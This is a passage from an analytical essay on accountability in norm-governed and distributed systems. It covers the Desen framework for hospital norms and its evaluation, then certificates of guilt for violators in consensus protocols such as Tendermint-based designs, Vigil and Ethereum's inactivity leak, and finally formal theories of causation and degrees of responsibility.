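| Strict | Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Strict | Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed | Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed | Medical emergency | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Relaxed | Server failure | 0.21 | 0.00 |

In regular practice, both sets of norms support 9 procedures, or 9/48 = 0.19. In the emergency, the strict norms support 5 and the relaxed norms support 35, or 35/48 = 0.73. The paper doesn't state how many of the 35 outside physicians perform, but only 30 matches the safety score, since 1 − 30/35 = 0.14. The hospital's own physicians therefore perform 5 procedures under either set of norms, and the relaxed norms add 30 by outside physicians.

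In the server failure scenario, the strict norms support no procedures, so their safety score is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined. The paper's table lists it as 1.00. This is defensible as a convention, since no outside physician operates, but it means that a hospital that treats nobody counts as perfectly safe. Under classical safety, the seller's agent that never starts also counts as safe.

The safety score measures the share of operations that the hospital's own staff perform. Disclosures, infractions and accounts do not affect it, so it falls if an outside physician operates and discloses nothing, but stays at 1.00 if a staff physician sells patients' records to a newspaper. Kafalı and colleagues present the two sets of norms as an example of how opening the hospital to outside experts can bring a gain without reducing safety, yet the safety score drops from 1.00 to 0.14 in the emergency.

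### How Desen restores time

In *Desen*, which covers both a hospital's software and its norms, Kafalı and colleagues reintroduce the order of events by giving every norm a lifecycle. A commitment begins as conditional. It becomes detached, or in force, when its antecedent occurs, and it expires if the antecedent can no longer occur. A detached commitment is satisfied when its consequent occurs and violated when the consequent can no longer occur. For a prohibition, these last two outcomes are reversed.

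The lifecycle must be able to record that an event can no longer occur, so *Desen* pairs each event with a complementary event that records this. If *operate* means that the physician operates within the set time, its complement means that the time ran out without an operation. An event and its complement cannot both occur, and whichever occurs is permanent.

In temporal logic, the complement of an event e is A G ¬e, which means that e occurs in no possible future. This gives a commitment a definite moment of violation, which may be a deadline or the point at which fulfilment becomes impossible for some other reason. If the seller burns the only copy of a rare book, the complement of *delivered* occurs at once, provided the system model contains no way to get another copy. Alpern and Schneider's definition, by contrast, still allows a continuation in which the book arrives.

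To check a design, *Desen* translates it into a model for NuSMV, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The requirements are formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which combines the operators A and E with operators such as G and F. Two of the hospital's requirements are:

A G ¬(¬*consent* ∧ *shared with third party*)

E F (*emergency* ∧ ¬*consent* ∧ *shared with family*)

The first formula forbids physicians from sharing health information with third parties without consent. The second requires that physicians be able to inform the patient's family in a national emergency when the patient cannot consent. The initial design prohibits all sharing without consent, so it satisfies the first formula but not the second.

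*Desen* catalogues patterns for repairing such designs. One repair relaxes the prohibition in emergencies, so that physicians can talk to relatives and to colleagues from outside the hospital. The hospital also prohibits those colleagues from passing the information on. Another repair replaces the prohibition on physicians with software that stops them from copying the record. Kafalı and colleagues expect norms to be cheaper than software but riskier, because people can violate them.

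Some patterns move a requirement from software to norms, or from norms to software. If a hospital's computers log physicians out after 15 minutes of inactivity, staff may share passwords to get around the interruption. The hospital can extend the limit to two hours and have physicians commit to logging out when they leave. It can also replace a duty to clear a shared computer's memory with a program that clears it automatically, and prohibit physicians from removing the program. People can forget such a duty, and in 2010 a failure to erase a photocopier's memory led to the disclosure of more than 300,000 patient records.

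### Verification still assumes compliance

*Desen*'s test of correctness discards the states in which a party has violated a norm, although a model that includes those states could show what happens after a violation. The test checks that there is at least one state in which the parties have satisfied all norms, and that the requirement holds on every path from such states. It therefore guarantees the requirement only if every party complies.

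The formula for this test also seems to lack a pair of brackets. For each norm, it reads A G *sat* → A F *r*, where *sat* means that the norm has reached its satisfied state and *r* is the requirement. In Kafalı and colleagues' code, *sat* is false at the start for every norm, so A G *sat* is false and the implication is true for any requirement. Their explanation suggests they mean A G (*sat* → A F *r*), which applies whenever a run reaches a state where *sat* is true.

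An earlier framework, *Revani* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2016), goes further in one respect by letting the designer choose whether to check only the runs on which everyone complies or to include runs with violations. Suppose a physician commits to logging out after reading a patient's record. If the model contains only compliant runs, every session eventually ends, as required. If it also contains violations, the model checker NuSMV finds a run on which the physician never logs out. The hospital then knows that meeting this requirement depends on the physician keeping the commitment.

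Neither framework checks that the physician has to answer for the open session. CTL could express this as A G (*bad* → A F *held*), but the model would need events for complaints and answers, and some reason to expect them to occur.

### The study with students

Kafalı and colleagues tested whether *Desen*'s patterns help people write norms. They recruited 32 computer science graduate students and divided them into two groups with similar experience. Both groups received a tutorial on norms, and one also received a guide to the patterns. The students then used pen and paper to write and revise norms for three scenarios: the privacy of health records, their security, and access to rooms and equipment in a university building.

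Two of the three researchers wrote model answers and marked the students' work. Coverage is the share of norms in the model answer that a student also wrote. Correctness is the share of the student's norms that appear in the model answer. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the patterns had no effect.

| Students | Coverage with patterns | Coverage without | p | Correctness with patterns | Correctness without | p |
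|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 62% | 0.66 | 67% | 62% | 0.55 |
| No knowledge of norms | 75% | 61% | 0.15 | 78% | 58% | 0.03 |
| No industry experience in conceptual modelling | 76% | 56% | 0.09 | 79% | 57% | 0.048 |

Across all students, the differences are small and could easily be due to chance. The students with patterns took slightly longer (63 minutes versus 58), mostly because they had more to learn at the start. They rated the patterns 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness.

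The paper claims significant gains for inexperienced students, but only the gains in correctness have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and even these are fragile. The lower two rows contain four comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely, and the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.0125. The subgroups were also small, since the 40% of participants with no knowledge of norms were about a dozen people across both groups. Everyone in the study wrote norms, so the study cannot show whether norms work better than a purely technical specification.

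### The simulated hospital

Kafalı and colleagues then simulated a community of 100 residents with one hospital. Residents fall ill at random, and outbreaks make all new illnesses critical. When the community's average health drops too low, the hospital declares an emergency and calls in outside physicians. A critically ill patient normally needs three time steps of treatment, but may recover in two if the family knows about the illness.

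The simulation compared five designs in eight settings. One design used only norms, one used only software, and a mixed design used software to stop physicians from publishing patient data online and norms for everything else. The other two combined answers from the students. The settings varied the number of physicians, the rates of illness and outbreaks, and how reliably outside physicians complied or the software worked. Each simulation ran three times for 10,000 steps.

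The two welfare measures, the number of residents still alive and their average health, both range from 0 to 100. Their labels are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables, so it is unclear which figures belong to which measure. The designs rank in the same order on both.

| Design | Average disclosures | Residents alive (or average health) | Average health (or residents alive) |
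|---|---|---|---|
| Norms only | 0.97 | 56.91 | 44.97 |
| Software only | None | 34.48 | 28.11 |
| Mixed | 0.19 | 59.15 | 46.65 |
| Students with patterns | 0.95 | 61.71 | 48.75 |
| Students without patterns | 0.97 | 57.63 | 45.55 |

The software-only design prevents every disclosure but has the worst results for patients, because the software sometimes fails while a physician is treating someone critically ill. This is again the trade-off between safety and liveness, although the pairwise differences in the welfare measures are not statistically significant. The mixed design has significantly fewer disclosures than the norms-only design and the design students produced without patterns.

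The design from the students with patterns scores highest on welfare. Kafalı and colleagues attribute this to its commitment to inform the family in an emergency. In the simulation, informed families speed up recovery, so the commitment directly raises the score. The design is also less representative than its name suggests, because the researchers built it from the answers of four students after excluding others for errors or for not using the patterns. It authorises physicians to inform the family at any time but also prohibits them from doing so outside emergencies, a combination that KONT would reject as inconsistent.

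Regimentation keeps disclosures low in the mixed design, where software blocks online publication. In all designs with norms, the hospital's own physicians comply 90% of the time, and outside physicians 70% or 90%, depending on the setting. These rates are fixed in advance, so the simulated physicians break norms at random, like unreliable machines, regardless of what they could gain or lose. Nobody complains about a disclosure or has to answer for one, so the simulation doesn't show whether accountability would make disclosures rarer.

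## Proving who broke a protocol, by contradictory messages or by silence

A promise to hold someone responsible for a failure means little unless someone can establish who caused it. Neither KONT nor *Desen* addresses this problem, but research on distributed protocols does, through guarantees called accountable safety and accountable liveness. If safety or liveness fails, the system must produce proof against enough of the violators and against no honest participant. Accountable safety is easier to achieve because a violator usually has to sign contradictory messages to break safety, but can break liveness by sending nothing.

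### Consensus and the one-third threshold

These protocols solve consensus, the problem of getting several computers, called nodes, to agree on one sequence of entries. Suppose that four independent firms, instead of a single bank, record the payments on a marketplace, and that each firm runs one node with its own log. Honest nodes follow the protocol, while the others are Byzantine and may do anything, as in the BAR model. Safety requires that the logs of honest nodes never conflict, though one may be longer than another. Liveness requires that every payment eventually enters every honest node's log.

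Nodes decide by signed votes, and the protocol must set a quorum, the number of votes a decision needs. Let n be the number of nodes and f the largest number of violators the protocol must withstand.

1. All f violators may refuse to vote. If the protocol is to make progress anyway, n − f votes must be enough.
2. Any two groups of n − f nodes have at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f nodes in common.
3. If all of these common nodes could be violators, they could vote for two conflicting entries and give both a quorum. To rule this out, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

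The protocol therefore withstands violators only if they make up less than a third of the nodes. This limit applies when nobody knows how long messages may take. If every message is guaranteed to arrive within a known time, some protocols remain safe and live even when almost all nodes are violators.

When the number of faulty nodes exceeds the threshold, the classical guarantees no longer hold. In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) ask whether the honest nodes can then at least prove who broke the protocol.

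### Two demands on a certificate of guilt

A certificate of guilt is evidence, checkable by third parties, that a named node broke the protocol. Lewis-Pye and colleagues require that a system issuing certificates after a failure never accuse an honest node and that it name a fairly large number of violators. The difficulty lies in meeting both requirements, since a system could meet the first alone by accusing nobody and the second alone by accusing everybody.

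The definition of a certificate enforces the first demand. A message m is a certificate of guilt for node p only if

no node ever obtains m in any run in which p is honest.

It is not enough that p is very probably guilty. For accountable liveness, however, the definition covers only runs in which the network and the number of violators stay within stated limits.

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt set out a similar pair of demands in *Accountability* (2010), where a judge examines the evidence after a protocol fails. Fairness means that the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol, and completeness means that the judge blames someone whenever the protocol misses its goal. The judge may also return an open verdict, for example that either the sender or the receiver misbehaved. The demand to name many violators is stricter, and it matters when a hundred nodes have conspired, because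 a system that removes only one of them will soon fail again.

### Contradictory votes

Let n = 3f + 1, the smallest number of nodes that can withstand f violators, with quorums of 2f + 1. Two quorums then have at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

nodes in common. If the nodes reach two conflicting decisions, at least f + 1 of them have voted for both. An honest node never does this, so their signed votes convict them.

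With the marketplace's four firms, f is 1 and a quorum is three. Suppose a buyer tries to spend the same €50 at a bookshop and a wine merchant. Nodes A, B and C sign the payment to the bookshop, while B, C and D sign the payment to the wine merchant. Once A and D compare their records, they have two contradictory votes from B and two from C, which anyone who can check a signature can verify. A and D each signed only one payment, so framing either of them would require forging a signature.

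This evidence does not depend on how fast messages travel, since a double vote still proves guilt if it arrives a week late. It also does not require most nodes to be honest. According to Lewis-Pye and colleagues, suitably designed protocols produce certificates of guilt even if all but two nodes are violators.

Contradictions are less obvious when nodes vote repeatedly. Tendermint, the protocol that Lewis-Pye and colleagues build on, runs through a series of views. In each view, a randomly chosen leader proposes a block of transactions, and the nodes vote on it in two rounds, each requiring a quorum of more than two thirds of the nodes. An honest node casts only one first-round vote per view, so conflicting decisions within a view expose double voters as before. But an honest node may vote for different blocks in different views, for instance because the first block failed to get a quorum.

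The protocol restricts such changes of vote with a lock. If a node casts a second-round vote for a block in view 5, it may later vote for a rival block only if the rival builds on a block that won a first-round quorum in view 5 or later. Suppose a leader in view 8 proposes a rival that builds on a block from view 3. A node that voted for the original block in view 5 and the rival in view 8 has broken the rule, although each vote looks acceptable by itself. If both blocks won their quorums, at least f + 1 nodes cast both votes.

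Proof can also come too late to be useful. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, nodes lock up deposits, called stakes, that the system can confiscate if they break the protocol. Suppose most of the nodes withdraw their stakes and then sign a second history of the ledger, which branches off at a point before the withdrawal. Their signatures prove that they broke the protocol, but there is nothing left to confiscate. Tas, Tse and colleagues (2022), in *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security*, prove that no live proof-of-stake protocol can rule this out without an outside source of trust. Their protocol, Babylon, regularly publishes short fingerprints of the ledger on Bitcoin to show which history came first. They found that this would cut the wait to withdraw a stake from weeks to less than five hours.

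### Why silence is harder to prove

Suppose nodes C and D stop voting. A and B are one vote short of a quorum, so the buyer's payment never goes through, and there are no contradictory messages to show anyone. A knows only that it has received no vote from C. C may never have sent one, or the network may have delayed it. B also can't rule out that A received the vote and is lying.

PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel presented in 2007, distinguishes between exposed and suspected nodes. A node is exposed if others hold proof that it misbehaved, such as two contradictory signed messages. It is suspected if it has failed to answer, and it can clear itself by answering.

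An accusation also needs a point at which liveness has failed. Eventual liveness never provides one, so the protocol must set a deadline. But a deadline helps only if honest nodes can be sure of meeting it, and they can't be under partial synchrony, the usual model of the internet. In this model, messages arrive within a known time Δ only after some unknown moment, and before then they may take arbitrarily long. An honest node's vote may therefore miss any deadline the protocol sets. Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove that accountable liveness is impossible in this model for protocols that withstand as many violators as possible.

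### A network that works most of the time

They therefore propose a model between partial synchrony and full synchrony. The model divides time into periods, and a period is good if every message in it arrives within Δ. In an x-partially synchronous network, at most a fraction x of the periods in any sufficiently long stretch are bad. The nodes know x and how long the stretch must be, but not which periods are bad. All periods are good when x is 0, and the assumption adds nothing to partial synchrony when x is 1.

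Lewis-Pye and colleagues consider the model plausible if Δ is a matter of seconds, a period lasts tens of seconds, a stretch lasts tens of hours and x is tens of percentage points. They argue that internet outages lasting longer than hours are exceedingly rare.

The length of the stretch is also the deadline for logging a transaction. If the transaction is still missing from too many honest nodes' logs after a full stretch, liveness has failed, and the certificates follow within two more stretches. If a stretch lasts 20 hours, a buyer whose payment is blocked has proof of who blocked it at most 60 hours after submitting it.

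The model guarantees that every message arrives within one stretch, so the nodes could run a protocol for synchronous networks and wait that long for each message. They could then tolerate almost any number of violators, but an ordinary payment would take many hours. The protocol by Lewis-Pye and colleagues keeps Tendermint's speed when the network is good, and uses the long stretch only to prove who broke the protocol.

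### From missing votes to a certificate

In a good period, if node p receives a proposal and immediately passes it on, every honest node has it within Δ. If p has not received a message by a certain time, no honest node had it Δ earlier, because that node would have passed it on. So p can work out from its own record which votes the other nodes should have sent, provided the network was good. Lewis-Pye and colleagues lengthen Tendermint's pauses between steps to leave time for these inferences. They also add a third vote, in which nodes confirm that all recent transactions have gone through. If too few confirmations arrive over a whole stretch, the nodes start trying to identify which nodes were responsible.

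A violator who is leader can spoil a view by proposing nothing. The other nodes then have nothing to vote on, so a missing vote can't count against them. The procedure therefore groups views into super-views. If fewer than half of the nodes are violators, the chance that ten randomly chosen leaders are all violators is below one in a thousand.

With 300 nodes, of which at most 120 are violators, the procedure runs as follows:

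1. The nodes note when each message arrives, and continually sign these records and send them to one another.
2. For each super-view, they check every record for missing votes. If p's record shows that q owed a vote and the vote is missing, p blames q.
3. A node draws heavy blame in a super-view if at least 180 records blame it. This is the smallest possible number of honest nodes.
4. The nodes list those that draw heavy blame in each super-view. They keep a super-view only if its list has at least 100 names and shares at least 80 of them with the lists of more than a fraction x of all super-views.
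5. They accuse each node that draws heavy blame in more than a fraction x of the super-views they have kept.
6. If more than half of the nodes sign an accusation against the same node, their signatures form a certificate of guilt.

Honest nodes are safe from this procedure because they never blame each other in a good super-view, meaning one with a good network and at least one honest leader. Only the violators could blame an honest node there, and there are at most 120 of them, too few for heavy blame. An honest node can therefore draw heavy blame only when the network is bad. (The exact theorem also accounts for the small chance that too many super-views lack an honest leader.)

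Step 4 never discards a good super-view. If payments stall in one, at least 100 violators must have withheld their votes, since the other nodes would otherwise have formed a quorum of 201. All the honest nodes blame them, so the list has at least 100 names. Two such lists contain only violators, of whom there are at most 120, so they share at least 100 + 100 − 120 = 80 names. If x is less than ½, more than a fraction x of the super-views are good, so each good list has enough matches. Bad super-views therefore make up at most a fraction x of those that remain, and an honest node cannot exceed the limit in step 5.

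### How many violators the procedure names

Suppose x is 0.2. In the good super-views, at least 80% of those kept, at least 100 violators draw heavy blame. In each of the others, at least 80 do, because its list matches at least one good list. On average, then, at least

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96

violators draw heavy blame in each super-view. A violator that escapes accusation can contribute at most 0.2 to this average, and one that the procedure names at most 1. If it names k of 120 violators,

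k + 0.2 × (120 − k) ≥ 96,

so k is at least 90. The same calculation for x = ⅓ gives 80.

The next table compares these results with the upper bounds that Lewis-Pye and colleagues derive on what any accountability procedure could guarantee for a protocol like Tendermint. They conjecture that the bounds apply to all consensus protocols with the same basic guarantees.

| Largest share of bad periods (x) | Violators named, out of 120 | Upper limit |
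|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 94 |
| ⅓ | 80 | 80 |
| 0.45 | 68 | 80 |

Even a perfect network does not expose all 120 violators, because only 100 of them need to stay silent to stall the system and the other 20 can follow the protocol.

A bad network lets more violators escape conviction. When x is ⅓, no one can guarantee convicting more than 80. Suppose 80 violators are silent throughout, and three other groups of 20 nodes take turns being silent, each for a third of the period. At every moment 100 nodes are silent, so no payment goes through. Two of the three groups are pretending to have network trouble, while the third is honest and has been cut off. An observer can't tell these groups apart, so only the 80 can be convicted without the risk of convicting an honest node.

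### Why both limits are necessary

Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove that accountable liveness is achievable exactly when x is below ½ and fewer than half the nodes are violators. The result applies to protocols that withstand as many violators as possible and remain safe under partial synchrony. Both impossibility proofs use runs that produce the same evidence but have different culprits.

An example with 300 nodes, split into two halves A and B, shows why there is a limit on violators. In one run, the nodes in A are violators and send nothing, while those in B follow the protocol. If payments stall, B must eventually obtain a certificate against some node in A. In another run, the nodes in A are honest, and those in B ignore them but otherwise behave exactly as before, so B can produce the same certificate against an honest node. This argument holds even in a perfect network, so faster messages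 would not help. A protocol could prevent the stall by letting either half continue alone, but if the connection between the halves then failed, they would produce conflicting logs even with no violators.

An example with seven nodes, where a decision needs five votes, illustrates the limit on x. Three nodes are in group A, three are in group B, and one is in neither. B is out of contact with everyone for the first half of a period, and A is out of contact for the second half. At most four nodes can communicate at any time, so no payment goes through. This could have happened in two ways. In the first, the nodes in B violated the protocol by falling silent, and the network later cut off A. In the second, the network cut off B, and the nodes in A later fell silent on purpose. The network is bad for half the period in both cases, and each message arrives at the same time in one case as in the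 other, so any evidence against B in the first case would also exist in the second, where B is honest.

Tas and colleagues had already shown that accountable liveness is impossible if half or more of the nodes can be violators. Their model includes users who are sometimes offline and have to reconstruct later what happened. They also found that an outside timestamping service such as Bitcoin does not help unless the nodes upload essentially all their data. A block's fingerprint on Bitcoin proves that the block existed at a certain time, but not that the nodes that made it shared it with the others. If the service could hold all the data, it could order the transactions itself, and the separate ledger would be unnecessary.

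These proofs also show that a certificate against a silent node is much weaker evidence than a pair of contradictory votes. Contradictory votes prove guilt regardless of network conditions or the number of violators. The certificate is the testimony of a majority, and it is conclusive only if the network was good often enough and that majority was not made up of violators. An outsider cannot verify either condition from the certificate. If 151 of the 300 nodes conspire, they can sign a certificate against any node.

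### Silence towards only some nodes

A violator can also send its votes to most nodes and withhold them from a few. In the protocol by Lewis-Pye and colleagues, honest nodes forward every vote they receive, so the deprived nodes usually get the missing votes from others. But Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *Vigil* that the violator goes unpunished and can keep trying, while everyone else must forward all votes in every view.

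They first prove that no protocol can guarantee convicting a node for silence towards f or fewer honest nodes, where f is the maximum number of violators the protocol withstands. Suppose there are 31 nodes, f is eight, and one node withholds its votes from eight honest ones. The other 22 cannot distinguish this from a case in which those eight are violators who threw the votes away and then complained. This is true even in a perfect network, because each node sees only the messages it sends or receives itself. The best possible threshold is f + 1, which is nine in this example.

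Their protocol, also called Vigil, can reach this threshold. It has an adjustable limit on the number of violators for which its accusations remain reliable, and reaches f + 1 if that limit equals f. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the limit for 31 nodes is ten:

1. After each round of voting, every node publishes a signed list of the nodes whose votes it has received.
2. Every node checks the others' lists. If a list claims votes that the checker has not received itself, its author must produce them.
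3. The checker counts two nodes as linked if each has listed the other's vote.
4. It removes every node with fewer than 20 links, and repeats this until no more nodes drop out.
5. It forwards missing votes among the nodes that remain. At the end of the view it signs an accusation against those it removed.

At least 21 nodes are honest, and each is linked to at least 20 other honest nodes, so they all remain. A node that withholds its votes from 11 honest nodes has at most 19 links, so every honest node removes and accuses it, and their accusations form a majority. Vigil can therefore catch a node that is only testing how many votes it can withhold without being caught, even if no payment has stalled.

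A violator that ignores ten or fewer honest nodes still escapes. Cheng and colleagues calculate that such silence can force the other nodes to forward up to n³/27 votes in each view, where n is the number of nodes, or about a million votes with 300 nodes. If no node is selectively silent and the network is good, they forward none.

The guarantee against false accusations in a single view assumes that messages arrive on time. When Cheng and colleagues tested the system with 2% of messages lost, convicting on f + 1 accusations would have falsely convicted 91.2% of honest nodes, but requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%. To convince an outsider despite bad periods on the network, the nodes have to combine accusations from many views, which works only if x is below ½. Vigil detects a subtler form of silence than the earlier protocol, but its proof of guilt depends on the same kind of assumption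 about the network.

### Ethereum's inactivity leak

Ethereum, a proof-of-stake blockchain, already penalises silence without any certificate of guilt. It finalises blocks only if nodes with at least two thirds of the total stake vote for them. When nodes with more than a third of the stake stop voting, its inactivity leak gradually reduces their stakes until the nodes still voting hold two thirds of what is left.

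For example, suppose 300 nodes have equal stakes and 120 of them fall silent. The remaining 180 hold only 60% of the total stake, which is too little to finalise blocks. Once the silent nodes have lost a quarter of their stakes, their combined stake equals 90 full stakes. The active nodes then hold 180 out of 270, or two thirds, and can finalise blocks again.

The leak takes stake from absent nodes whatever the reason for their absence, so an honest node that loses its internet connection during such a stall is penalized just as a saboteur is. As a verdict of guilt, the leak therefore fails the first demand on certificates. One can defend it as a charge for absence that implies no blame, just as a seller may owe a refund for a parcel that a storm destroyed. It would then be a means of restoring liveness, not a form of accountable liveness. Lewis-Pye and colleagues describe it as a heuristic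 with no formal specification and unclear guarantees.

Even nodes that never miss a vote can lose stake, as Tas and colleagues show with an attack by half of the nodes. The attackers stop voting on the public ledger and secretly build a second one, where the honest nodes appear absent because they don't know it exists. The leak reduces the attackers' stakes on the public ledger and the honest nodes' stakes on the secret one. If both halves start with equal stake, each holds two thirds of the stake on its own ledger once the other has lost half. The attackers then publish the secret ledger. A user who has been offline sees two ledgers, each showing a different half of the nodes as absent, and cannot tell which was public from the start. The user may well conclude that the honest nodes are guilty.

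### What these proofs assume

Contradictory messages can also be proof of wrongdoing in ordinary trade. If a seller signs contracts to sell the only copy of a rare book to two different buyers, and the buyers find each other, they have the equivalent of a double vote. But their proof depends on agreement that there is only one copy and that the same seller signed both contracts. Consensus protocols settle such matters in advance, which buyers and sellers often cannot do.

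A consensus protocol specifies which message each node must send and when, so the other nodes can recognise a missing vote. A contract of sale leaves far more open, such as whether a strike at the port excuses a late parcel. Many breaches also leave no trace in the messages between the parties. For example, a seller can sell the buyer's address to a third party while still sending the buyer every message that is due and contradicting none of them.

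The nodes also know one another's identities from the start, and each has a single public key that others use to check its signatures. On an open marketplace, a seller who can create accounts freely could supply most of the witnesses, so accusations from a majority of them would prove nothing. Proof-of-stake systems make it expensive to create many nodes by requiring a deposit for each one.

Finally, the nodes have all adopted the same procedure for reaching a verdict from accusations, including how many it takes to convict. A buyer and a seller from different marketplaces may not recognise the same procedure, and there may be no other witnesses to apply it to. With only two participants, a single violator is half the group. If the seller says the file was sent and the buyer says it never arrived, nobody can tell from their two records alone which of them is lying.

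## Causation and shared blame

A certificate of guilt proves that someone broke a protocol, but not that the breach caused the harm. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with the film *Flight*. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a flight, and the plane goes into a dive because of a part that the maintenance staff should have replaced. Both the pilot and the staff broke their rules. The pilot might only lose a licence, whereas people who cause a fatal crash could go to prison for manslaughter.

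Harm can also occur when every party follows its norms. Suppose the marketplace allows sellers to publish their customers' surnames and home towns, and allows carriers to publish maps of their deliveries without names. Anyone who combines the two may be able to work out where a buyer lives. When Datta and colleagues turn from causation to blame, they exclude such cases by requiring that the harm never occur on a run where every party follows its norms. If it does, the norms are at fault, and the buyer should complain to the marketplace that wrote them.

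### Why the record alone does not settle the cause

Datta and colleagues argue that accountability is not a "trace property", their term for a set of runs. Accountability depends on causation, which depends on what would have happened on other runs.

Suppose a packer leaves the seller's warehouse unlocked, and a thief walks in and takes the buyer's parcel. If the door had been locked, the thief might have given up or broken a window. The log is the same in both cases, because the door was unlocked in both. But the packer's mistake caused the loss only if the thief would have given up. So no set of runs can consist of exactly those in which the mistake caused the loss, since it would have to both include and exclude the same run.

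The thesis concerns only who caused a harm, so a log can still settle other accountability questions. For example, two contradictory votes prove a breach regardless of what would have happened otherwise, and a log can show whether the seller answered for a disclosure. A rule against scapegoating is therefore a property of runs if it protects parties who broke no norm, but not if it protects parties who caused no harm.

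Küsters and colleagues use a judge that examines the evidence after a protocol fails. They state rules of the form "if the run looks like this, blame these parties". Datta and colleagues see their own work as a way to justify such rules.

Accountability might then seem to be a hyperproperty, which is a set of properties. A system corresponds to the set of all runs it can produce, so a hyperproperty specifies which systems are acceptable. For example, the requirement that third parties learn nothing about where the buyer lives is a hyperproperty, because checking it means comparing runs with different addresses.

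Datta and colleagues do not make this claim, and it does not follow from their thesis. A verdict about causation concerns one run of a system, not the system as a whole. One could instead require that, on every harmful run, the marketplace hold accountable exactly those who caused the harm. But the system's own runs may not be enough to determine who caused it. The verdict also depends on the programs, because Datta and colleagues test what happens when they alter them. For example, a program that always sends the number 1 and a program that copies a message that is always 1 behave identically until someone changes the message.

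### The compromised notaries

In the paper's main example, a customer logs in to a server with a password. To check that an encryption key belongs to the server, the customer asks three notaries who owns it and accepts the majority's answer. An attacker intercepts the login request and replies with its own key. All three notaries wrongly confirm that this key belongs to the server, so the customer uses it to encrypt the password. The attacker decrypts the password and gets into the account. Meanwhile, a second user exchanges messages with the server, although neither of their norms provides for this. The second user then exchanges messages with a third user.

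Datta and colleagues start from the log and the programs that the parties actually ran:

1. They look for a minimal beginning of the log that makes the break-in inevitable. Each program's steps must stay in order, and each message must reach the same recipient. The exchange between the second and third users drops out.
2. They remove steps that only allowed other programs to continue. To test a step, they replace its result with an arbitrary value and check whether the break-in still happens. The second user's exchange with the server drops out. So does any one notary's answer, because the other two still form a majority.
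3. This leaves three alternative causes. Each consists of the attacker, the customer, the server and a different pair of notaries.
4. To get from cause to blame, they remove the customer, who followed the norms. They also remove the server as a "harmless deviant". It broke its norm by answering the second user, but its norm prescribed the steps that contributed to the break-in.

The attacker and the notaries remain. Each notary belongs to two of the three causes, so none is cleared just because the other two notaries would have been enough for the break-in. Datta and colleagues add that blame depends on intention, knowledge and foresight. For instance, if a hacker had altered a notary's database, the notary might have helped cause the break-in without being at fault.

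This method provably finds at least one cause for every violation of a safety property, provided that the order of unrelated steps doesn't matter. The proof relies on the point at which a safety violation becomes certain, because step 1 works on the log up to that point. A liveness violation has no such point, so the proof covers a parcel that never arrives only if the contract sets a deadline.

The method also requires access to the programs. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious party's program may not be available, and a seller suspected of selling addresses has little reason to hand over its program.

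### Correcting the faulty components

Gregor Gössler and colleagues use the log, each component's specification, and information about which actions depend on which to identify causes. Datta and colleagues describe the method as keeping the longest part of a faulty component's record that meets the specification and replacing the rest with correct behaviour. A set of faulty components is a necessary cause if correcting that set would have prevented the violation.

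In the notary example, correcting the attacker prevents the break-in. Correcting any two notaries also prevents it, but correcting only one does not, so any pair of notaries is a necessary cause. The method never considers the customer as a cause because it examines only components that broke their specifications. It assumes that at least one component did so, which excludes cases like the delivery maps.

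A correction also affects everyone who interacts with the corrected component. If two notaries had told the truth, the customer would not have sent the password, and the rest of the log would have differed. According to Datta and colleagues, an early version of Gössler's method missed some causes because it did not fully account for such effects. Later versions also replace the parts of the log that the faulty components may have affected.

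In *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)*, Dimitrova and Prabhu (2019) give algorithms to determine which of the components that broke their specifications are liable for a safety violation. They assume that the analyst has the components' specifications but not their programs.

### Degrees of responsibility

These methods refine a test that goes back to David Hume, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The simple test fails for the notaries, because each can say that the break-in would have happened anyway.

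Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a less strict test. They describe a situation with variables, such as each notary's answer, and equations for how the variables affect one another. In outline, A is a cause of B if both happened and B would depend on A after some permitted change to other variables. If one notary had told the truth, each of the other two answers would have been decisive. By symmetry, all three false answers are causes.

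In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern turn this into a measure. If k is the smallest number of changes needed before B depends on A, then A's degree of responsibility for B is

1/(k + 1).

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive. The last three rows of the table apply the formula to other cases.

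| Case | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A voter in the majority, 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A voter in the majority, 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| One of the three notaries | 1 | 1/2 |
| One of ten sellers who each publish the same address | 9 | 1/10 |
| One of 120 silent nodes out of 300, when 201 must vote | 20 | 1/21 |

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But a court could not use the degrees directly to divide compensation, because they add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one, rather than to 1.

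The ten sellers illustrate a problem with measuring responsibility for overdetermined harm, where each contribution alone would have been enough to cause the harm. A seller who is the only one to publish the address has a degree of responsibility of 1. If nine others also publish it, that seller's degree drops to 1/10, although its conduct is no better. By this measure, a seller could reduce its responsibility by recruiting accomplices. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) mentions that the law may sometimes treat everyone who is sufficiently responsible as fully blameworthy.

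One could also assign blame to the group first and then divide it among the members. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers fishermen who together leave no fish for the future. As a group, they have a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, because they could have agreed to stop. The paper suggests that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide this blame among the fishermen, but leaves the question open.

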